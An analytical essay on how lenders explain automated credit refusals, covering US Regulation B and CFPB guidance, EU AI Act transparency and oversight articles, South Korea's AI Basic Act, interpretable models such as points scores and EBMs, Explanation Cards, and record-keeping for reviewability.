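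The regulation predates modern machine learning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for it, explained in two circulars how it applied to complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also said that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate them.

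Circular 2023-03 covers the sample form in Regulation B, which has a checklist of common reasons for denying credit. If a lender's real reason is not on the list, it is not allowed to tick the closest one instead. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars had only interpreted the duty to give reasons, so the duty remained. Section 1002.9 does not exempt complex models, and a lender that cannot identify the factors its model scored has no obvious way to comply. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's public position on harder cases, particularly how thoroughly a lender must check a SHAP ranking before it copies the top four factors into a letter.

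The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the changes, lists adverse action notices among the parts the CFPB left untouched. American lenders therefore still have to give specific principal reasons.

The amendments may nevertheless make a true reason less useful to the person who receives it. For almost 50 years, Regulation B had recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient business justification. Suppose women in the lender's area hold permanent jobs less often than men. Before July, the refused woman could have used the reason "no stable job" as the starting point for such a claim. Under the amended regulation, the Act does not support claims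 of this kind. She would have to show that the lender intended to disadvantage women, for instance by choosing the job requirement as a stand-in for sex.

According to NCLC, disparate impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the new rule, arguing in part that it conflicts with the Act.

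State rights to an explanation are still developing. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that let people ask a business what logic an automated system used to make a significant decision about them and what the outcome was. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so many loan applicants will gain little.

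Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required operators to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to state how, and how much, the AI system contributed to it. The legislature delayed the law until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps a duty to inform people about the system's part in an adverse decision. As of December 2026, refused borrowers in either state therefore still rely mainly on federal law to get reasons.

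### Explanation or justification

Górski objects that all these rules risk giving people the wrong thing, because an account of how a model reached its output may be accurate without showing whether the decision was right. A refused applicant needs a justification that sets out the facts of her case, the legal and contractual rules that apply to them, and an argument connecting the two, each of which she can dispute. Being told that her age of 55 contributed 40% to the refusal gives her little she can use.

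The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the grounds on which they defend it). Judges give the parties a reasoned judgment that a higher court can review, and nobody expects them to also report what happened in their brains while they were deciding the case. Judges who rely on an expert must still give their own reasons, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same.

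Górski supports this with studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers saw the output of explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which highlighted the passages that had mattered most for a classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and did not know how to interpret these highlights. In another study, tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use.

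Part of this objection is already law. The CJEU rejected bare formulas as explanations, and EU data protection guidelines that Górski cites ask organisations to explain why they consider each category of data pertinent. The Consumer Credit Directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. An applicant who learns that a lender counted her choice of supermarket against her can argue that the lender should not have considered it.

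But she can make that argument only if she knows the lender used her choice of supermarket. This is the main reply to Górski, and it has support from the CJEU, which reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A lender can almost always find a respectable justification afterwards. The bank that would have approved a man could defend refusing the woman by citing her income and her short time in her job, and those facts would be correct, but the defence would leave out her strongest ground for complaint.

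The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks for the same reason. An appeal court can review the evidence and decide whether the result was right, whatever went on in the first judge's mind. A refused borrower usually has no such appeal, and in a discrimination case the question is what caused the decision. A separate justification can also keep a system from being examined. In the *Loomis* case, which Górski himself mentions, American courts accepted that a program for predicting reoffending could remain secret because there was a separate rationale for the decision.

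Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, using data about the case and the output of explanation methods. He acknowledges that these models sometimes present false information as fact, and proposes constraining them with logical rules based on expert knowledge. Without a reliable check, such a system would produce plausible but unfaithful explanations in large numbers.

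A justification is therefore useful in addition to a true reason, but dangerous as a substitute for one. American credit rules require only the true reason. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must tell her if it was a principal reason for refusing her a loan, but does not have to explain what the car's age has to do with repayment, even if she cannot see the connection.

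## The view that only models people can read should make such decisions

A lender that owes applicants the true reason for a refusal could meet this duty much more easily by using a model simple enough for people to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions should generally be made with such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that if an explanation agreed with a complex model on every possible input, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore disagree with it somewhere. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant cannot know which group she is in.

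Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly can give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS does not use it.

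Rudin's argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole model, but a counterfactual is a much narrower claim. "We would have approved you if you had had a job and savings" can be exactly true of a model with millions of weights, although there are mathematical limits to how much a short explanation can truthfully convey. Rudin thinks counterfactuals are still not enough, because decision-makers often know things that are not in the database. COMPAS, for instance, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know this, and they would see that the factor was missing if they could read the model.

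Babic and Cohen (2023) make a legal version of the argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because a separate method produces a reason that fits the output, with no guarantee that the decision was made for that reason. Such a reason may not tell people what to change. Reviewers also cannot rely on it to learn the actual grounds for the decision, and it cannot support blame, since blaming people usually requires knowing why they acted. The EU's highest court later required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and an insincere explanation could easily fail to meet that standard.

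Nicholson Price, reviewing the article for Jotwell, adds that people who compare their explanations may lose trust in the system if the explanations seem to describe different rules. But explanations can differ for good reason, since the refused woman and her neighbour should get different letters. With a readable model, both could look up the rule and see that the letters are consistent.

Unlike Rudin, Babic and Cohen accept that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate, for example in medicine. They want lawmakers to face the choice between readability and accuracy openly.

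### A points score for the loan

The lender in the example could print its whole model on a card. An applicant gets one point for a stable job and one for enough savings, and needs two points for approval.

| | Refused woman | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job (1 point) | 0 | 1 |
| Enough savings (1 point) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |
| Points still needed | 2 | 1 |

The card includes the pass mark, so she can see that she needs both. The equal numbers from LIME and SHAP did not show this. She can also check the lender's arithmetic, and so can a reviewer years later.

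Criminologists and doctors have designed scoring systems like this by hand for decades. A 1928 score for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well". Modern software chooses the points from data. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that fit past cases well, and penalizes each line on the card. One of its scores uses five lines, all about age and earlier arrests, to estimate the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A total of 1 point means a risk of 50%, and 3 points mean 88.1%.

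A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. The program CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of errors on the $n$ past cases, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find the best list, which predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups:

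- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Broward County data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

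Additive models can handle more detail. They give each input its own curve, so the lender reads one value off the income curve, another off the debt curve, and adds them up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes the general form as

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_i$ is the curve for input $x_i$, and $g$ converts the prediction $y$ to the scale on which the values add up. The optional last sum lets two inputs act together, and each such pair appears as a contour map instead of a curve. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a common version that builds its curves from many small decision trees.

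### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. The claim covers only data with meaningful columns, such as income or the number of late payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between readable models and black boxes on FICO's data.

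The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that readers might find it "absolutely magical" that simple, accurate models exist for so many datasets. Rudin's explanation is that a limited amount of data usually leaves room for many different models that predict about equally well, which researchers call a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This conjecture is plausible, but it does not guarantee a simple model for any particular dataset.

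Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, agreed in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) that readable models are preferable when they are equally accurate, but thought that using only such models was often a severe limitation.

Large comparisons now test this better. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, including several on lending. For yes-or-no outcomes they report the AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows their results for tuned models. LightGBM, which combines many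 decision trees, is included as an example of a complex model.

| Data | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German consumer credit | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Coupon offers to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.851 |

On the home equity and credit card data, EBM closes almost nine tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best one. Scores on the German data vary by about 0.02 between test splits, so the differences there mean little. In the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, the random forest beat logistic regression, which is one of the simplest readable models. An additive model might have closed much of that gap.

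The claim can fail even on ordinary tables, as the coupon data show, and it fails more badly on some physical measurements. EBM's typical error in predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section was 1.96, compared with 1.11 for the best tuned model. Over all 51 datasets, the best result had an error on average 15% lower than tuned EBM's and 9% lower than tuned LightGBM's.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes such losses to data in which many inputs act together. A sum of separate values can express the lender's rule, because a pass mark of two points makes both conditions necessary. It can't express a rule that approves people with exactly one of the two, because if a job or savings alone earned enough points for approval, having both would earn even more. On Koike's bicycle rental data, allowing EBM to use pairs of inputs reduced its typical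 error from 99.8 to 49.4, but the best complex model still did better, at 40.6.

Complex models have also improved since 2025. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena ranking of June 2026, which rates models the way chess players are rated. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, leads EBM by 401 points, so it should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. In the 2025 ranking, the leader was 277 points ahead of EBM. The ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so they do not show whether a lender would notice the difference.

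Rudin distrusts comparisons on fixed datasets because people who can read a model use it to find mistakes in the data. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains. TabArena cannot measure this benefit because it leaves each dataset unchanged.

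Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would do best. A lender that wants a good readable model would therefore have to try several methods, and those that search for the smallest models take much longer to train.

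### Images, free text and language-model agents

The case for readable models is much weaker when individual variables mean nothing by themselves, as with the pixels in an image. Rudin accepts that neural networks are far ahead on images. As a partial answer, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's throat. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from, and the comparisons actually determine the result. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a user can see that it matched two throats but not why.

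Readable models are even harder to build for free text. A points score can sort messages by the words they contain, but nobody has a readable model that can summarise a medical history as a language model does. Nobody has a readable substitute for agents either, which are systems in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps. A rule that only readable models may make decisions would therefore bar language models and agents from making them.

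As a compromise, a lender could have a language model read bank statements and fill in "stable job" and "enough savings", then use the points card to make the decision. The card would still be easy to read. But if the language model mistook a permanent job for a temporary one, the lender would apply the card's rules correctly to a false entry, and the applicant would need to see that entry to correct it.

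### Misreadings, long lists and stand-ins

People can misread a readable model too. Koike complains that EBM's curves are often too jagged and too numerous for anyone to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative, BAM, allows only single smooth hills or valleys, each over two inputs. With 15 of them, BAM was about as accurate as additive models without pairs, but its typical error on the bicycle data was 66.0, well above the 49.4 of EBM with pairs. Even among additive models, the one that is easier to read can be less accurate.

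The curves may also reveal less about the world than they seem to. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns. A credit officer might see risk dip at age 40 in one model and find no dip in another that predicts equally well. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But they may choose a model because it confirms what they already believed.

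A readable model rules out a false account of how it works, provided the lender sends the applicant the rule it really uses. It does not guarantee that a busy credit officer will catch the model's errors, and experiments are needed to find out whether officers do. The points card also would not stop the refused woman from concluding that she could never repay a loan.

Length is also a problem, because a list of 200 rules is no easier to use than a black box. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The size penalty in CORELS is meant to prevent such lists. Rudin adds that a large model can still give each person a short explanation. If a lender has 50 separate grounds for refusal and an applicant meets only one, she needs to read only that one. This does not work for an if-then list, where rule 40 applies only to people whom the first 39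 did not catch, so a full explanation must include those 39 as well. A reviewer checking the whole model must read every rule with either design.

Readable models can also discriminate through stand-ins. Removing sex from the card does not prevent this if the card counts permanent jobs and women in the area hold them less often than men. Rudin replies that bias is easier to find and debate when everyone can see the model. That is clearly true of open discrimination. Anyone who reads the Florida rule list can see that it treats young men differently from young women. With a stand-in, the card shows only that a permanent job counts, so a reviewer also needs data on who has one, but at least knows which data to ask for.

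Companies have little reason to offer such models, because it is hard to charge for a rule that fits on a card. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. On the home equity data, the outcome would depend on whether 0.799 counts as equal to 0.801, so the law would have to set a margin. A milder proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would need no margin, and regulators and customers could see how much accuracy the lender gains by using a model that people cannot read.

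## The view that operators must say what an explanation leaves out

Supporters of acknowledgment duties would let organisations use opaque models as long as they are honest about how little their explanations cover. A lender, for example, could tell an applicant that her low savings were only one of the grounds for refusal. She would then probably ask about the others before she starts saving.

An acknowledgment duty can take two forms. One is disclosure, where an organisation states that it used AI, what part the AI played, and where people should not rely on its output or explanation. The other is a sign-off, where an overseer records that they saw a recommendation and accepted or overruled it, ideally with reasons. In the loan example, the extra sentence in the letter is a disclosure. A sign-off would be a note in the lender's file, such as "Saw the recommendation to refuse and agreed,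 because the applicant has no job and savings of only $1,000," with the credit officer's name and the date.

The applicant can use a disclosure before she acts on the letter. She will probably never see the sign-off, which helps a reviewer find out whether a person really considered her case. The EU AI Act imposes several disclosure duties but rarely requires a sign-off.

### Four articles of the EU AI Act

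| Article | Who has the duty | Main content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Tell the operator what the system can and cannot do, and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that overseers can understand, question and override it | Same dates |
| 26 | Operator | Appoint competent overseers, and inform workers and affected people | Same dates |
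| 50 | Provider or operator | Disclose that people are dealing with AI or seeing certain AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union set the later dates in its July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, and postponed the rules for credit assessment, among other uses. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms both new dates for operators.

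In December 2026, Article 50 is therefore the only one of the four that is binding. Official advice on the others is also incomplete. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in May, in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, that the Commission had issued draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk, but that guidance on how to comply was still to come.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain the system's output and give operators the information they need to interpret that output.

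Suppose a provider sells the lender a tool that always returns a single reason, even for applicants who failed on several counts. Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to disclose this. The limitations it lists concern the system's performance, and a model can predict repayment very accurately while its explanations mislead people. But the provider must also make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", and a lender can hardly interpret the output without knowing that reasons are missing. The article can therefore reasonably be read as requiring the provider to warn the lender. The applicant never receives the provider's instructions, so the warning helps her only if the lender passes it on.

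According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The last requirement is weak, because a credit officer can know that people trust scores too much and still trust the next one. Experiments are needed to show whether reminders change what officers do.

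The closest thing to a sign-off in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The article has no similar rule for loans, so one credit officer is enough.

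Article 26 sets out the operator's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the lender must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, although a bank can meet that duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. An employer that wants to use a high-risk system at work must first tell the affected workers and their representatives.

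Paragraph 11 of the same article is the one that would apply to the refused woman. Operators that use a system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to "assist in making" them, must inform those people. This covers the lender even though its credit officer makes the final decision. But the lender only has to tell her that she is subject to the use of such a system. It could comply in one sentence, without mentioning the model's part in the decision or the grounds missing from the letter. To learn more, she would have to use her right to an explanation.

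Article 26 does not generally require overseers to record why they followed or overruled a recommendation. The exception is biometric identification from recorded footage or images, where the police must document each use in the case file. Operators must also keep the logs a system generates, but a log can show that an officer clicked "accept" at 10:14 without showing whether the officer read anything.

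Articles 13 and 14 may not apply in full, even in 2028, to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a new paragraph that lets the Commission limit these articles where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The paragraph does not mention Article 26, so operators' own duties stay the same.

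### What counts as telling someone

Article 50 covers more systems, including many that are not high-risk. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Operators must tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deep fakes and some published texts. The marking rule took effect later, on 2 December, for systems already on the market before August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*.

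The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give preventing overreliance as one purpose of telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. But the guidelines exclude back-office decision-support tools whose users see only an output and cannot interact with the system. The lender's scoring model would normally be such a tool. If the lender also has a chatbot that answers questions about refusals, Article 50 covers it. The applicant would then learn that a machine is explaining the refusal to her, but not whether the explanation is faithful or what it omits.

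The guidelines are stricter about the form of a notice. Mentioning a chatbot only in the terms and conditions does not count as informing people. A general banner such as "Services on this website use AI" is also inadequate on a site with several services, as is a purely technical statement that the system uses large language models. A single prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice and complaints handling. It also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing them.

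These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies that breach the duties themselves can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

Article 50 normally requires an organisation to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, but the organisation need not do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking does not count, and neither does "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". If AI makes substantive changes to the text after the review, the exemption lapses.

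The standard applies only to published text, but it would also work well for credit officers. Comparing the applicant's bank statements with the model's inputs counts as reviewing the recommendation, but checking that the form is complete and clicking "accept" does not, even though both leave the same signature in the file.

### South Korea's wider and looser notice

South Korea already has a notice duty that extends further into decision-making. Its AI Basic Act and a decree that fills in the details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act sets special rules for "high-impact" AI, which operates in certain listed fields and can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights.

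In South Korea, companies that use AI to provide a product or service must tell people in advance. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's overview, concludes that this duty appears to apply even when customers never interact with the AI, if the company uses a high-impact system to serve them. If the lender's model counted as high-impact, a Korean borrower would already be entitled to notice. A borrower in the EU must wait until December 2027 for equivalent notice under Article 26.

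The Korean notice may be much easier to miss. Under the decree, a company can put it in a user manual or the terms of service, which the European guidelines reject for chatbots. The company needs no notice if the use of AI is obvious. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that South Korea also requires human oversight of high-impact systems, and that startups have complained that the law's wording is vague.

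Both laws are better at making organisations admit that they use AI than at making them admit what their explanations leave out. An applicant refused on a bank's website may well have guessed that a computer was involved, but she also needs to know what she can safely conclude from the reason the bank gave her.

### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a more specific disclosure, an Explanation Card that accompanies an individual explanation and lists which conclusions the reader can and cannot draw from it. The organisation providing the explanation would be responsible for working this out, since it has access to the model and can test it.

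They illustrate the need with a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income or balance will never count against her, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that people in a similar position would get the same advice. All of these assumptions could be false for a complex model.

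Their sample card is for a different applicant, whom a model refuses for having no savings. They trained the model on German credit records old enough to be in Deutsche Marks (DM). In substance, the card contains:

- **The advice.** She should open a savings account and raise her savings to 100 DM.
- **What keeps it valid.** It holds as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
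- **What may void it.** Other changes, for example in her job or the number of people who depend on her, may lead to another refusal.
- **Who else it fits.** Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

Few applicants would guess the condition about the checking account. Someone who visits a bank to open a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same day, and so lose the loan. The ordinary explanation, "You need savings of 100 DM," would be true but would not warn her about this.

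On a second sample card, for a model that predicts income, the advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice holds only if the person stops at a master's degree, because a doctorate might undo it. This detail could embarrass the organisation that uses the model, which is part of the card's value, because the oddity would otherwise stay hidden.

### How the card defines stability

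The second part of the card depends on a mathematical property. Let $f$ be the model's score, $t$ the score needed for approval, and $x_C$ the profile that the bank advises the applicant to reach. This counterfactual is stable if there is a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every feature such that

$$l < x_C < u \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \ge t \;\text{ for all } x \text{ with } l < x < u$$

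The limits form a box around the advised profile, and the model approves everyone inside it. A limit can be infinite, in which case the feature can rise or fall by any amount.

Suppose that "enough savings" in the running example means $5,000, and that the refused woman has $1,000. The advice "get a stable job and have $5,000" is correct but not stable, because the model would refuse someone with $4,999, so no box around $5,000 contains only approvals. The advice "get a stable job and have $5,500" is stable, because the model approves anyone with a stable job and more than $5,000. To meet the definition, the lender must therefore leave a margin above $5,000. A search for the nearest successful change, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, would tend to stop at the $5,000 threshold.

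The last part of the card uses another property, stability around the input. It requires a box around the applicant's present profile $x_0$ such that

$$f(x) < t \le f\bigl(x + (x_C - x_0)\bigr) \;\text{ for all } x \text{ in the box}$$

The model refuses everyone in the box now and would approve them all after the same change. The advice to the refused woman is, in effect, to get a job and add $4,500 to her savings. This works for anyone without a job who starts with more than $500 in savings. It would still work if the lender's record of her savings were slightly wrong, which can give her some comfort.

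Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative about the model. A continuous function can pass through any finite number of points, so knowing that the model approves one exact profile does not determine its answer for any other applicant. Adding that more savings would never hurt covers only a single line of profiles, and the chance that a real applicant falls exactly on that line is zero. A box has volume, so it gives the model's answer for some people other than the one who asked.

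Even a tiny box satisfies the theorem. A lender might truthfully offer advice that holds only for savings between $5,499 and $5,501. The card shows these limits, so the reader can see that the advice is worthless.

### What a card may still leave out

The sample loan card comes from a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. This makes the limits easy to find, because the answers that lead to an approval already define the box. Günther and colleagues also show a random forest where working more hours makes the advice fail. A lender using such a model would need another way to prove that every profile in a box gets approved. If the lender tested only a sample of those profiles, it should say so on the card too.

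The card also leaves gaps that matter to applicants. It does not list age among the things that can change safely, so a 26-year-old who needs a year to save cannot tell whether her next birthday will void the advice. The calculation also describes only the current model, so the limits may no longer hold if the bank retrains or replaces it before she reapplies. A lender could add an expiry date or promise to honour the advice for a year.

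Cards are harder to write for feature attributions. The paper's second main example is for a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a heart disease prediction. A plot may show SHAP values for age rising with age among similar patients, even though making this patient older would lower the predicted risk. This can happen because the other features' SHAP values can also change with age, and the plot for age does not include them.

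To show this, the card plots how the prediction changes when age is varied for each of the 50 most similar patients, with lines around the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning against using it that way. A card can therefore show that an explanation does not support the way most people would read it, which few companies would volunteer about their own product.

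Günther and colleagues think the cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and give operators material to draw on when someone demands an explanation. Software could fill in most of the text from a template. They have not yet tested whether applicants or doctors understand the cards better than ordinary explanations.

### Who takes the blame

An organisation can also easily use a duty to acknowledge limits to protect itself. The lender might add to every letter, "This explanation is approximate and may not reflect all relevant factors." This is true of almost any model and doesn't help the applicant decide what to do. If she wastes a year, the lender can reply that it warned her. The disclaimer makes the misunderstanding look like her fault, even though she had no control over the model or the letter.

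Sign-offs can do the same to the credit officer, who did not choose the model, cannot inspect it and does not decide how many files arrive each day. If the officer accepts a wrong recommendation, the file names the officer but not the manager who bought the system. An officer who overrules the model and approves a borrower who later defaults is even worse off, because the record shows that the model was right. The officer's safest choice is to agree with the model, which is the habit that oversight was supposed to prevent.

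In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". He points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. Requiring people to sign off on a result does not explain how the model reached it.

The AI Act places its duties on organisations. The European Commission's guidelines state that employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers, so the company has to comply and pay any fine. A lender also cannot use the officer's signature to avoid the high-risk rules. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Article 26 also requires the operator to give overseers authority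 and support, and it would be hard to call two minutes per file "necessary support". None of this stops a lender from disciplining the officer internally.

A better answer is to make disclosures specific. If the lender writes that it will approve the applicant with a job and more than $5,000, then refuses her when she has a job and $5,500, she can use the two letters to show that its statement was wrong or that it changed the model. A vague disclaimer protects only the lender, because it can never be wrong. Legislators who want acknowledgment duties to help the applicant should require disclosures to state conditions and limits that she can check, as an Explanation Card does.

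Sign-offs are harder to fix because an officer who must give a reason can copy the explanation from the screen. The file then contains the same possibly false reason twice, once with a human signature. A fairer rule would require the lender to record what the officer could see, how much time they had and whether they were free to disagree. A reviewer who finds that one officer signed 200 refusals in an afternoon could then hold the lender responsible for the workload instead of blaming the officer for each signature.

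## The view that records matter more than explanations

Some researchers think records protect people better than explanations do. If a lender can show who chose its model, who changed it, who approved it and what happened in each case, a reviewer can hold someone responsible for a bad decision, even if nobody can explain how the model works inside.

### Reviewing the process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call this approach reviewability in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They took it from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, and judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rely on correct facts, avoid even the appearance of bias, and not hand the decision over entirely to someone else.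 Judges can check these requirements without knowing what the official was thinking.

Cobbe and colleagues want to borrow the method from public law without imposing public-law standards on private lenders. To find out whether a lender relied on something irrelevant, a reviewer would look at the factors the model's designers selected, the training data, the data entered for this applicant, and the output the credit officer saw. If a blacklist entry caused the refusal, the reviewer would find it in the file, whereas an explanation of the model would miss it. The method also leaves less work for the applicant. Cobbe and colleagues see no clear reason why members of the public should have to evaluate the models that make decisions about them, especially when they have little choice about being subject to them.

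They divide the life of a system into four stages. The examples in the last column apply these to the loan.

| Stage | Steps | A record the lender could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Minutes of the meeting that decided to automate credit checks |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The reason for counting only permanent contracts as "stable" jobs |
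| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The applicant's data, the model version, the officer's screen and the letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | An auditor's findings and what the lender changed afterwards |

Many of these records concern human choices that an explanation of the model would not reveal. COMPAS, the American system for predicting reoffending, is an example. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. A system cannot satisfy both standards of fairness when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, so someone had to choose between them. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record such choices so that others can dispute them.

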